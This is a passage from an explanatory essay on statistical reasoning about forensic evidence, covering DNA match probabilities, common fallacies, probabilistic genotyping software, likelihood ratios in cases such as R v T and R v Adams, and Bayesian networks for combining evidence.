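Most full profiles are so rare that a survey of realistic size would never find one. Analysts therefore count alleles, which are common, and calculate the rest. Kaye (2016), in *The Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, shows how this works with the laboratory reports on Troy Brown, whom prosecutors in Nevada charged with rape in 1994. At one locus, Brown had two copies of an allele labelled 3. In a sample of white Americans tested by the FBI, 21.6% of the alleles at that locus were of this type. If people choose their partners without regard to this gene, the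 chance of inheriting the allele from both parents is:

0.216 × 0.216 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%

This pair is common enough to count directly, and 9 of the 148 people in the sample (6.1%) had it, which roughly matches the model's prediction. For a person with two different alleles, the analyst multiplies the two alleles' frequencies and doubles the result, because either parent could have supplied either allele.

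The analyst then multiplies the figures for all the loci. For six loci, the Nevada laboratory got a random match probability of 1 in 18,900 among white Americans, 1 in 4,800 among Hispanic Americans and 1 in 2,460,000 among Black Americans. These figures are all for the same profile, and they differ because each assumes that the unknown other man came from a different population.

Multiplying across loci assumes that people inherit the alleles at one locus independently of those at another. Around the time of Brown's trial, several population geneticists warned that this might not hold in real populations. But scientists can test the assumption on samples of people, which nobody could do for yellow cars and ponytails in Los Angeles. Current kits test about 15 to 27 loci. According to *Autosomal STR Markers for Forensic Genetics*, the probability that two unrelated people have the same profile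 on such a kit is typically below 1 in a million billion, but for siblings it is generally between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

For a clean sample from one person, the likelihood ratio is simple to calculate. If the accused left the stain, the probability that the profiles match is about 1. If an unrelated person left it, the probability is the random match probability, P. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/P, so a random match probability of 1 in 10 million gives a ratio of about 10 million.

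### Opposite mistakes about the same match

Dawid gives an example in which the random match probability is 1 in 10 million and 30 million people could have committed the crime. A prosecutor who commits the fallacy described earlier says that the chance of innocence is 1 in 10 million. A defence lawyer replies that about three innocent people among the 30 million would also match. The lawyer argues that the accused is therefore one of four people who match, so the chance of guilt is only 1 in 4 and the DNA proves very little.

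The figure of 1 in 4 is correct if there is no other evidence at all. The prior odds are then about 1 to 30 million, and multiplying by 10 million gives 1 to 3. But the match has raised the probability of guilt from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 4, so it is wrong to say that it proves very little. The defence's calculation also treats everyone in the country as equally likely to be the culprit. Suppose that the other evidence narrows the field to the accused and 3,000 other men, all equally likely. Then:

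posterior odds = 10,000,000 × 1/3,000 ≈ 3,333 to 1

That is a probability of 99.97%. The defence lawyer's mistake, often called the defence fallacy, is to keep using the 1 in 4 after hearing evidence that rules out most of the 30 million.

Sometimes there is little other evidence, because the police found the accused by searching a DNA database. In *Probability and Evidence*, Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain why people have disagreed sharply about these cases. Suppose that the random match probability is 1 in 10 million, and that a database holding 3 million of the 30 million possible culprits produces only one match. The search has cleared everyone else in the database, which leaves 27 million other people who might have been the source. The odds that the accused is the source are therefore 1 to 2.7, slightly higher than the 1 to 3 they would have been if only the accused had been tested.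 Yet in 1996 the US National Research Council recommended multiplying the random match probability by the size of the database, which would turn 1 in 10 million into 3 in 10 and make the match look almost worthless.

Mortera and Dawid reconcile the two approaches by showing that they address different hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 10 million for the hypothesis that this man is the culprit, but only about 3.3 for the hypothesis that someone in the database is. The second hypothesis has far higher prior odds, at 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 30 million, so both calculations give posterior odds of 1 to 2.7. An expert who reports only the likelihood ratio must therefore say which two hypotheses it compares, or a court could combine it with the wrong prior odds.

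### Doheny and Adams, and McDaniel v. Brown

The English Court of Appeal had already set out guidelines on DNA evidence in *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), before Sally Clark's trial. The expert may state the random match probability and, with suitable data, roughly how many people in the country would share the profile, but not how likely it is that the accused left the stain. The judge then tells the jurors that the accused is one of the few people with that profile, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether he left the stain.

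This guidance starts with the defence's calculation and avoids the defence fallacy by directing the jury to the rest of the evidence. It works well when the group of matching men has four or five members. But with a random match probability of 1 in a billion, the expected number of other matching men among 30 million is 0.03, and a juror could easily take that to mean that the accused must be the source.

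Brown's case shows what can happen without such a rule. At his trial, the prosecution relied on a third laboratory report, which covered different loci and gave a random match probability of 1 in 3 million. The analyst, Renee Romero, told the jury that there was a 99.99967% probability that the DNA in the semen was the same as Brown's. She appears to have committed the prosecutor's fallacy by subtracting the random match probability from 100%, and to have miscalculated, since the subtraction gives 99.99997%.

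Brown also had four brothers, and Romero understated the chance that one of them would match. Full brothers have at least a 1 in 4 chance of sharing both alleles at any one locus, however rare the alleles are.

Two lower federal courts ruled in Brown's favour, but in *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010) the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected their reasoning. The Court identified both errors in the testimony but held that the undisputed match and the other evidence were enough to support the conviction. It did not decide whether giving a jury such a false probability violates the right to due process, because that question had not been properly before the lower courts. The ruling is therefore weak authority for the view that courts can tolerate a misleading number if the rest of the case is strong.

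### Laboratory error

The random match probability describes how rare a profile is, so it leaves out the chance that someone swapped two tubes or contaminated a sample. Suppose that the random match probability is 1 in a billion, and assume that the laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1 in 1,000 people who were not the source. The probability of a reported match if the accused was not the source is then about:

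1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000

The likelihood ratio is about 1,000, not a billion. Testing more loci would hardly change it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from error. The difference between the two ratios can change the outcome of a case. If the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 3,000, a likelihood ratio of a billion raises them to about 333,000 to 1, whereas a ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 3.

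Nobody knows the true error rate for difficult samples. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found that analysts generally do very well in proficiency tests. But most of these tests use DNA from one person, or large quantities of DNA in simple two-person mixtures. Good results on them are weak evidence of how often analysts make mistakes on harder samples, such as a few skin cells from a door handle.

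Contamination also matters more than it used to, because laboratories can now get a profile from so little DNA that they may detect traces a fingerprint brush carried onto the evidence. An average error rate may not suit a particular case. For example, if a second laboratory tests a separate part of the stain and gets the same result, a swapped tube becomes a much less likely explanation, though contamination at the scene remains possible.

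A correct match does not show how the DNA got there. Butler and colleagues note that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can have similar likelihood ratios but very different value as evidence. People can pick up someone else's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object the other person never touched.

### What the software does with a mixed sample

If a sample contains DNA from several people, there is no single profile to look up. *First impressions matter* describes how such samples turned a simple multiplication into a "statistical nightmare", because analysts had to allow for several possible numbers of contributors and for peaks that might be noise. Probabilistic genotyping software is the profession's answer. It works roughly as follows:

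1. The laboratory copies the DNA and a machine records the result as a graph with peaks. The position of a peak identifies an allele, and its height gives a rough idea of how much of that allele was present.
2. The analyst chooses how high a peak must be to count, where the program needs such a threshold, and estimates how many people contributed.
3. The program proposes an explanation of the peaks, with a pair of alleles for each contributor at each locus and a share of the DNA for each person. It calculates how probable the observed peaks would be if that explanation were true.
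4. The program tries a great many explanations and gives more weight to the ones that fit the peaks better.
5. The program compares the weighted explanations with the accused's profile and calculates a likelihood ratio.

The calculation in the third step has to allow for several ways the graph can be wrong. An allele that is present may produce no visible peak (drop-out), and a stray fragment of DNA may add a peak that doesn't belong (drop-in). Copying also produces small false peaks, called stutter, which look much like the peaks from someone who left only a little DNA.

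A small invented example shows how the weights lead to a ratio. Suppose that only two allele pairs could explain one contributor's peaks at a locus. Pair A has a weight of 0.8 and 2% of people have it. Pair B has a weight of 0.2 and 10% of people have it. If the accused has pair A, the likelihood ratio for that locus is:

0.8 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.8 / 0.036 ≈ 22

If the contributor's alleles had been certain, the ratio would have been 1/0.02, or 50, so the uncertainty has cut it by more than half. If the accused had pair B, the ratio would be about 6. The program combines these ratios across all the loci, so the overall ratio can reach the millions even when no single locus is strong evidence by itself.

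The main older method in the United States calculated the share of people whom the mixture would not exclude. It could not handle drop-out and ignored peak heights. In *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014) compared methods on mixtures from 72 criminal cases and argued that the thresholds used by human analysts discard considerable identifying information. Perlin's company makes TrueAllele, but Butler and colleagues also consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures.

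The two most widely used programs are STRmix and TrueAllele, according to *When algorithms testify*. Both report a likelihood ratio that compares two accounts of the DNA mixture, one in which the accused contributed to it and one in which an unknown person did instead.

American analysts often add a verbal label to the likelihood ratio. On the scale the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, a ratio from 2 to just under 100 is "limited support" and one above a million is "very strong support". On a British scale used at the time of *R v T*, a ratio from 10 to 100 was "moderate support", so a ratio of 50 would have received a stronger label than on the American scale.

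A high ratio can also mislead when the prior odds are low. Fenton (2020) points out that a mixture may contain all of a suspect's alleles even though no contributor has that profile, because different people supplied different alleles. Fenton shows that the likelihood ratio can then be very high while the probability that the suspect contributed remains very low.

### How laboratories test the programs

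A laboratory can test this software on mixtures it makes from the DNA of people whose profiles it knows. It checks that the ratio is above 1 for real contributors and below 1 for everyone else. The ratio should also move towards 1 as the amount of DNA falls, since there is less information. FBI standards require American laboratories to test their mixture methods on the range of samples they expect to see in casework.

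Some of these tests are large. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* cites a study of STRmix in which 31 laboratories tested 2,825 mixtures and obtained consistent performance. The NIST review describes a 2024 experiment in which three laboratories ran STRmix on identical files from 265 samples. Each laboratory made 913 comparisons to real contributors and 56,857 to non-contributors, and over 92% of the ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. This agreement shows that the program gives similar answers when people give it the same data and choose comparable settings, but it doesn't show that those answers are right.

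Relatives are a harder test because they share alleles. *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors* compared each mixture with 202 unrelated non-contributors, and with 50 simulated siblings and 50 simulated children of each contributor. *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems* ran 152 real mixtures from Portuguese police files through three programs. Police files contain the damaged and uneven samples that analysts face, but no one knows for certain who contributed to them, so researchers can use them to check whether programs agree but not which one is right.

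Butler and colleagues tried to assess how reliable this work is and concluded that they could not. Published studies and laboratory summaries often left out the individual ratios or the details of the samples. Several laboratories offered to let the reviewers inspect their data privately, but the reviewers refused because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. The reviewers also concluded that no overall reliability figure could apply to a particular case. A court needs to know how the program performed on samples with a similar number of contributors and amount of DNA to the sample in the case.

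A laboratory knows who contributed to its test mixture, but not what the likelihood ratio should be. Butler and colleagues say there is "no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample, because the number depends on the model and the analyst's assumptions. Tests can show whether a program separates contributors from non-contributors, and whether high ratios for non-contributors are as rare as they should be, but not that a ratio of 24 was correct and 240 was wrong.

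### One sample, two programs

The difference can be much larger than that. In a federal drug case in California, laboratories ran both programs on the same item of DNA evidence. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that both results favoured the defendant, meaning the DNA was more probable if he had not contributed. The ratio was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the reference population. On the American verbal scale, the STRmix result is limited support and the TrueAllele result is very strong support for the same conclusion.

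Thompson went through the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the models, the thresholds for counting a peak, and the estimated shares of the mixture. He also criticised what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, disagrees. Its *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* says that the programs received different amounts of data, because STRmix ignores peaks below a threshold and TrueAllele uses all of them. On this account, each program's answer was right for the data it had.

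That explanation may well be correct, but it does not help a juror much. In *TrueAllele solves uninterpretable DNA in mother and daughter double homicide*, Cybergenetics also reports that changing the peak threshold in STRmix produced ratios that differed by as much as a factor of a trillion. If so, a setting the analyst chooses in advance can matter more than almost anything else in the case.

The sample contained very little DNA, and disagreements are usually smaller with better samples. The NIST review summarises a 2024 study by Greenspoon and colleagues, who made 152 comparisons between the same two programs. The ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of the comparisons and differed by a factor of at least 10,000 in 26%. The researchers judged that only 9% of the differences would affect the conclusion about whether a person had contributed. In the worst case, a mixture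 of four people's DNA, TrueAllele calculated that the results were more than ten million times more probable if the person had not contributed, while STRmix calculated that they were more than a million times more probable if he had.

### Who supplies the rest

Forensic scientists argue that the expert should report the likelihood ratio, and that the fact-finder should supply the prior odds and decide what the two imply together. Mortera and Dawid reason that prior odds depend on the other evidence and may reasonably differ from one juror to the next, so they are not a proper subject for expert testimony. A DNA analyst, for example, has no special knowledge of whether an alibi witness is lying.

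The division is less clear than it sounds. The statisticians Lund and Iyer (Iyer also co-wrote the NIST review) argue that a likelihood ratio expresses the personal judgment of whoever assigns it, so jurors cannot simply adopt the expert's ratio and multiply their own odds by it. Other statisticians answer that the expert's ratio is advice, which the fact-finder may accept, reject or adjust. That is a good answer in principle, but jurors who have heard only that a program returned 1.2 million have no sensible way to adjust that ratio unless someone tells them that another program returned 24.

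The division also fails if the expert's ratio covers less than the jurors think. They need to know whether it allows for laboratory error and whether it compares the accused with a stranger or with his brother. If these questions are left to cross-examination, the outcome depends on whether the defence lawyer knows to ask them.

### R v T

DNA has better population data than any other kind of trace. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal in England had to decide whether an expert could use the same reasoning for shoe marks. Police had found marks at the scene of a murder and a pair of Nike trainers at the defendant's house. The expert, Ryder, worked for the Forensic Science Service. He assumed that the defendant's shoes would certainly leave marks like these, and estimated how many other shoes would. Kaye sets out the calculation in *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012):

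| Feature | Assumed share of other shoes that would match | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole pattern | 20% | 5 |
| Size | 10% | 10 |
| Wear | 50% | 2 |
| Damage | nearly all | 1 |
| All four | 1% | 100 |

The total equals the ratio for the mark in Reed's case. The inputs varied a good deal in quality. The 20% came from shoes the service's laboratories had examined. About 3% of shoes in a trade database were the right size, and Ryder raised this to 10% because a mark does not show the exact size. The figure for wear was his own estimate.

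The jury heard none of this. Ryder reported "moderate" scientific support for the view that the defendant's shoes had made the marks, a phrase he took from a table that he did not mention. Under cross-examination he gave different numbers, saying that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole pattern over a decade and that British shops had sold nearly 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven or eight years. In *Bayesianism Not Banned in Britain* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi works out that the trial figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 13,200, which makes the evidence look more than 100 times stronger than Ryder's own calculation did.

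The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. It held that keeping the calculation from the court was "contrary to principles of open justice". It also held that the data on shoes were too poor for any such formula, and that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. A shoe expert could say that the defendant's shoes "could have made" the marks, and could go further from experience if the size or pattern was unusual.

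Few people have defended keeping the calculation secret, but forensic scientists objected to the rest of the ruling. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, point out that "could have made" is true of any matching shoe, however common, and that jurors may hear it as "probably made". They mention the murder case against Barry George, where finding a particle of firearm residue in his pocket was equally probable whether or not he had fired the gun. Telling a jury that the particle "could have come" from the gun would have been accurate but badly misleading. They also note that the court, while warning against misuse of statistics, committed the prosecutor's fallacy in one paragraph of its judgment.

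Kaye also argues in *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part II)* (2012) that experience alone can hardly entitle an expert to say that particular shoes probably left a mark if he lacks the data to estimate how often other shoes would leave one like it. His opinion still depends on how common the shoes are, and leaving out the number makes this harder to see.

The court's criticism of the data was stronger, though not all its reasons were good. It complained that the service's database held only 8,122 shoes, when people in Britain buy 42 million pairs a year. Redmayne and colleagues reply that opinion polls need only about 1,000 voters. Which shoes are in the sample matters more than how many. The pattern made up 20% of the shoes in the database but, on the figures given at trial, only about 0.3% of sports shoes sold. Redmayne and colleagues think the 20% figure may have been more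 relevant, because the database contained the shoes of people suspected of crimes. But a discount on that model at a local shop could have made both figures wrong for the neighbourhood, and no one had measured this.

Shalizi found that the judgment changed much less than newspapers suggested when they reported that a judge had banned Bayes's theorem from British courts. Nobody in the case had used the theorem, since Ryder never assigned prior odds. The three judges accepted likelihood ratios for DNA, left room for other fields with good data, and said they were following earlier decisions, including one in the case of Denis Adams. Redmayne and colleagues agree that the ruling is a binding precedent only for footwear. They dispute that it followed from Adams's case, which concerned jurors using the theorem to reach a probability of guilt, not experts using likelihood ratios to form an opinion.

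### A ratio from a machine and a probability of guilt

An AI system that compared shoe marks and reported a likelihood ratio could fit into this practice. Its makers would have to state the two hypotheses, test the system on marks from known shoes in similar condition, and show that their data covered the shoes people wear in the area. A system that met these requirements would answer the main objection in *R v T* better than Ryder did. Courts have accepted ratios from STRmix and TrueAllele, although both programs are too complicated for anyone to check by hand. Even after years of testing, their answers can depend heavily on the settings.

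The 80% in Reed's case is a different kind of number. To reach it, a system would need the ratio for the shoe mark, a figure for how many other men fitted the neighbour's description, and some view on whether the neighbour was mistaken and whether Reed was really asleep at home. A laboratory can test that ratio by repeatedly pressing known shoes into wet mud, but it has no comparable way to test the rest.

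## Combining all the evidence into one probability

In 1970 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed a way for jurors to combine a statistic with the other evidence in a case. They imagined a woman found stabbed to death in a ditch. Her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before and had hit her at other times, and the knife carried a palm print like his. The print was incomplete, so an expert could say only that no more than one person in a thousand has such a print.

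As Tribe (1971) explains in *Trial by Mathematics*, each juror would first decide, from the quarrel and the earlier violence, how likely the boyfriend was to be the killer. An expert would then show the jury one row of a table like this, and each juror would look up the new probability:

| How common such prints are | Juror who started at 1% | Juror who started at 25% | Juror who started at 75% |
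| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Finkelstein and Fairley tried the method in an informal survey. Most participants ended up with a higher probability than they had reached without it, and Finkelstein and Fairley thought the evidence justified the increase.

The table is based on the assumptions that the killer was certain to leave such a print and that, if the boyfriend was innocent, a print like his would be on the knife only by coincidence. But if the knife came from a kitchen he used, his print might well be on it even if he was innocent. The likelihood ratio would then be far below 1,000. Reed's shoe mark would be weak evidence for the same reason if he had fitted cupboards in that kitchen the day before.

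Forensic scientists recommend the same division of labour for DNA evidence. Lund (2022) calls it a "hybrid modification" of Bayes's rule because it mixes two people's judgments.

According to Michael Risinger's introduction to Park, Tillers and colleagues' *Bayes Wars Redivivus* (2010), the debate over such methods dominated evidence scholarship for nearly two decades, then died down without agreement. Meanwhile, an English defence team tried the method with a real jury.

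### R v Adams

In January 1995 a jury convicted Denis Adams of rape. (He was not the Adams of *R v Doheny and Adams*.) His DNA matched the semen and he lived locally, but nothing else connected him with the crime. According to the Open University's *Bayesian fundamentalism*, the victim had described a man aged 20 to 25. Adams was 37, and she thought he looked 40 to 42. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and she told the court he did not resemble her attacker. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi, which the prosecution did not challenge.

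The prosecution put the random match probability at 1 in 200 million. The defence said that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, might be more appropriate. It also feared that any such figure would make the jurors forget the rest of the evidence, so it called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show them how to put everything into one calculation. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give the illustrative inputs:

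- The prior odds of guilt were 1 to 200,000.
- The victim's failure to identify Adams had a probability of 0.1 if he was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/9.
- The alibi had a probability of 0.25 if he was guilty and 0.5 if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

With the prosecution's DNA figure, the sum is:

posterior odds = 200,000,000 × 1/9 × 1/2 × 1/200,000 ≈ 56

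The three DNA figures give very different answers:

| Random match probability | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 million | about 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | about 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | about 1 to 1.8 | 36% |

Balding (1997) reports in *Probable cause* that the defence suggested final odds as low as 3 to 1. None of these rows gives that figure, so the defence must have varied its inputs.

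The calculation did correct a mistake that a juror might naturally make, which is to think that a match as rare as 1 in 2 million makes an alibi irrelevant. At that figure, the DNA alone would give odds of 10 to 1 for guilt, but the alibi and the failed identification turn them into odds against guilt.

The weak point was the ratio of 1/9, which rests on the unmeasured assumption that a victim faced with her real attacker would do this badly only one time in ten. If the true figure were three times in ten, the ratio would be 1/3, and the odds of guilt using the defence's DNA figure of 1 in 20 million would rise from 5.6 to 1 to about 17 to 1. The jury convicted Adams anyway. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they ignored the calculation or made it using the prosecution's DNA figure.

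The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in April 1996 because the trial judge had incorrectly summed up the defence's evidence on Bayes's theorem. The judges also said that the jury should never have heard this evidence, but neither side had argued that point, so their remarks did not bind later courts.

At the retrial that September, the judge allowed the method over the prosecution's objection. This time the defence, after consulting the prosecution, gave the jurors a form with spaces for their own probabilities, and the jurors received calculators to work out the result. They convicted Adams again. In October 1997 the Court of Appeal, led by Lord Bingham, dismissed his second appeal and called the method "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". The judges held that, unless a case had special features, experts should not encourage jurors "to attach mathematical values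 to probabilities arising from non-scientific evidence".

Rose, Hidden and Buxton (1996) gave the fuller reasons in the first judgment, *Regina v Adams*. They wrote that jurors evaluate evidence by applying their common sense together, and that a formula intrudes on a task that belongs to jurors alone. They called it "essentially artificial" to put a percentage on one item of evidence in isolation. Two jurors who broadly agreed about the alibi might still choose different numbers for it, and the average would represent neither juror's view.

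Jurors who disagree about the probability of guilt can get different averages depending on the method they use. Suppose one juror in Adams's case arrives at 98% and another at 36%. The average of the two probabilities is 67%, but the equally respectable method of multiplying their odds together and taking the square root gives about 85%. Jurors can't use Bayes's theorem to settle their disagreement, because it is a rule for how one person should update their beliefs.

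If a machine did the arithmetic and averaging for jurors, much of what the court said about confusion would no longer apply. But all twelve jurors would then have one set of numbers chosen for them, which strengthens the objection about the jury's own task.

### The starting point

The 200,000 in the Adams calculation was roughly the number of men in the area at the time. If the rapist could have been any of 2 million men, the odds of guilt would have been 5.6 to 1 instead of 56 to 1, even with the prosecution's DNA figure.

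Aitken and Taroni use the term "relevant population" for the group that the criminal must have come from, and they concede that people dispute whether anyone can define or count it. It can even depend on what the accused says. In 1992 someone murdered an English tourist in Hamilton, New Zealand, and a witness saw a man of Maori appearance running away. If the accused says he was not that man, the killer was still probably Maori. If he says he was that man but did not kill anyone, the killer could have been anybody in the country. A system therefore can't settle the population without the accused's account, and defendants do not have to give one.

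A system can use a description of the criminal to narrow the population or to supply a likelihood ratio, but not both. The neighbour's description has already narrowed the population of Reed's estate to 26 men, so a system that then raised the odds because Reed fitted it would be counting the description twice. In Adams's case, limiting the population to men aged 20 to 25 would have excluded him before anyone considered the DNA evidence.

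Since prior odds of zero would make conviction impossible, supporters of the method need a different number for the presumption of innocence. Balding suggests that the accused should start with the same odds as any other possible culprit. This is a reasonable reading of the presumption because it treats the accused like everyone else, but it protects some people much more than others. Adams would start at about 1 in 200,000, whereas if cash goes missing from a locked office and only four people have keys, each of them would start at 25%.

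A system could instead start from the share of past defendants who were guilty. Apart from the legal objection to holding the charge against the accused, this can count the same evidence twice, because police and prosecutors usually charge someone on the evidence that the court is about to hear. If a system starts Reed at 70% on this basis and then multiplies the odds by 100 for the shoe mark, it will report 99.6%. But if the police charge only men whose shoes match, every defendant has matching shoes, guilty or not, and the mark should leave Reed's probability at 70%.

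The fact that a defendant was charged adds new evidence only if the police know something that the court won't hear. They sometimes do, for example from an informer's tip. But a court that keeps such material from the jury can hardly allow it to raise the prior odds of guilt, where the defence cannot cross-examine anyone about it.

### Evidence that overlaps

The Adams calculation multiplied the likelihood ratios for three items of evidence. This is correct only if the items are independent of one another both when we assume that he was guilty and when we assume that he was innocent. Otherwise the ratio for each new item has to take the earlier ones into account:

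ratio for E₂ after E₁ = Pr(E₂ | guilty and E₁) / Pr(E₂ | innocent and E₁)

Tribe notes that John Kaplan, whose 1968 article opened the modern debate, had overlooked this.

Treating related evidence as independent can reverse the answer. The victim described a younger man, failed to pick Adams out and said in court that he did not look like her attacker. The defence sensibly counted this as one item of evidence, since a witness who had a poor view of her attacker could easily be wrong all three times. If it had counted three independent items with a ratio of 1/9 each, the odds of guilt, using the prosecution's DNA figure, would have fallen from 56 to 1 to about 0.7 to 1, and Adams would have seemed more likely innocent than guilty.

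### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each circle, or node, stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. The nodes with arrows pointing to a node are called its parents, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

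The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three nodes. One stands for the claim that the suspect committed a murder, and arrows lead from it to a blood match and to an eyewitness report. The suspect starts with a 1% probability of guilt, and the other two tables are:

| Evidence | Probability if he did it | Probability if he did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His blood type matches the stain | 100% | 6.3% |
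| A witness reports seeing him nearby | 70% | 40% |

The software calculates the probability of guilt for any combination of evidence. With the blood match alone, it is 14%. If the witness reports not seeing the defendant, it falls to 7%, and if she reports seeing him, it rises to 22%. The probability stays this low because it started at 1% and neither item is strong enough to make up for that, though many people would guess higher when both items point to him.

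Suppose a second witness also reports seeing him. If she is as reliable as the first and her report is independent, the probability of guilt rises from 22% to 33%. But if the two women are friends who discussed it beforehand, the modeller draws an arrow from the first witness to the second. The modeller might estimate that, once the first has reported seeing him, the second has a 95% chance of agreeing if he is guilty and a 90% chance if he is innocent. Her evidence then has a ratio of only 1.06, and the probability of guilt rises to just 23%.

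The extra arrow increases how many numbers the network needs. The original network needed five, one for the starting probability and two for each item of evidence. The second witness needs four more, because her table has to cover guilt and innocence both when the first witness reports seeing him and when she doesn't. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k numbers, so one with ten parents would need 1,024.

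A network still needs far fewer numbers than a description that makes no assumptions about which propositions affect which. For 30 yes-or-no propositions, such a description takes more than a billion numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents takes at most 240. The network needs fewer because the modeller leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. If such a claim is wrong, the software will calculate a wrong answer without any warning.

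### Where the numbers come from

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, built a network for an invented murder that closely follows a real Californian case. A police officer saw the defendant running from a park where someone had just stabbed a drug dealer, and the defendant had the victim's blood on his clothes. He said that he had gone there to buy drugs and had seen a third man do it. Mortera and Thompson supplied these probabilities, which they describe as subjective judgments:

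| Evidence | If he was the killer | If he was only a witness | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He was running near the scene | 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The victim's blood was on his clothes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A local resident saw no one else | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| He refused to answer police questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

The calculation started with even odds, so these four items alone would give odds of about 38 to 1, or 97%. Most of that comes from the two items hardest to measure. The figure of 9 depends on how likely a local resident was to notice a third man at night in a dark part of the city. The figure of 3 depends on how often innocent people refuse to talk to the police. In the United States, prosecutors generally may not use silence after arrest and a warning as evidence of guilt, and without that item the odds fall to about 13 to 1, or 93%.

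Mortera and Thompson invite readers to try other numbers because they wanted to study the order in which evidence emerges, not to estimate anyone's guilt. An AI system that gives jurors a probability of guilt would need a stronger justification for the numbers it uses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers eyewitness evidence harder to quantify than a blood match, but points to recent studies of its reliability. These studies can show how often witnesses in general are right, but they leave the doubt about any single witness, as in Collins. Motive is even harder to quantify. To put a ratio on the quarrel in Finkelstein and Fairley's case, someone would need to know how often people who kill their partners quarrelled with them the night before, which police files might show, and how often people who do not kill their partners have such a quarrel, which hardly anyone records.

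The mathematician Ronald Meester, who advises Dutch courts on statistics, thinks most such numbers have no basis. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, discusses two attempts to calculate a probability of guilt in the Simonshaven case, a Dutch killing in which the main alternative suspect was an unknown man in the bushes. In one, Christian Dahlman estimated that a bundle of evidence was five times more likely if the defendant was guilty. "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Meester asks. These ratios are multiplied together, so if six of them are each twice as high as they should be, the final odds are 64 times too high.

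The other attempt was a network by Norman Fenton and colleagues. It looked very different from one that Dahlman had drawn but not published. Meester concludes that two teams working independently will always produce vastly different models, so the final number means little. Fenton's team did test how the answer changed when they adjusted their inputs, but small changes to one network do not show what answer a different network would have given.

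The model also had to ensure that exactly one of the two suspects was the killer, but using a single node for this would have made the tables too large for the software. The team instead used two nodes, tied together by an imperfect method, and told Meester that they thought the resulting error was small.

Numbers from different sources can also be inconsistent with one another. Meester shows that if the probability of A is 80% when B is true and 50% when B is false, its overall probability cannot be 20%, because it must lie between 50% and 80%. He found an inconsistency in one Bayesian report submitted to a court. Properly built Bayesian networks prevent this error, which is one of the better arguments for using them.

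By 2019, Dutch courts had received at least five reports with calculations covering a whole case, and had dismissed them all. One court accepted that the method might help find the truth but held that probability theory could not answer the final question of proof. Another doubted that anyone could assign reliable numbers to the components, and warned that numbers create an impression of objectivity. Professional judges made these decisions, so the English worry about confused jurors does not explain them.

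### What supporters reply

Supporters of the method blame much of this resistance on poor understanding. In *Bayes and the law* (2016), Fenton, Neil and Berger argue that lawyers misunderstand the theorem, that experts have relied too much on single likelihood ratios, and that Bayesian networks could meet most of the objections. According to Science News' *Courts’ use of statistics should be put on trial*, they accept that the theorem has had little effect on legal practice outside paternity cases.

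A network can handle more than its critics sometimes allow. Meester gives the timing of a suspect's first account as an example of something that is hard to express in probabilities, but Mortera and Thompson's network does express it. In their case, the defendant said that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy", and a DNA expert reported that an unidentified bloodstain had a profile much more common among Samoans than in most other populations. They assigned a 100% probability that a guilty man would name a Samoan if he had already seen the DNA report, and a 5% probability if he had not. An innocent man who had seen a Samoan commit the killing would say so either way. So if the defendant had read the report, his story does not help to distinguish this innocent man from a guilty one. If he had not, it favours the innocent man by 20 to 1.

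The node for this story needs 12 columns of figures, but the reasoning is clear, and a defence lawyer could explain it to a jury without the figures. Dahlman similarly defends networks as models of our reasoning, not of the world, that help us avoid fallacies. Meester answers that a number such as 5 is a claim about the world, and that the reasoning would still hold without it. In his own casework he uses Bayesian logic to help courts think, and includes numbers only if they are well founded and relevant.

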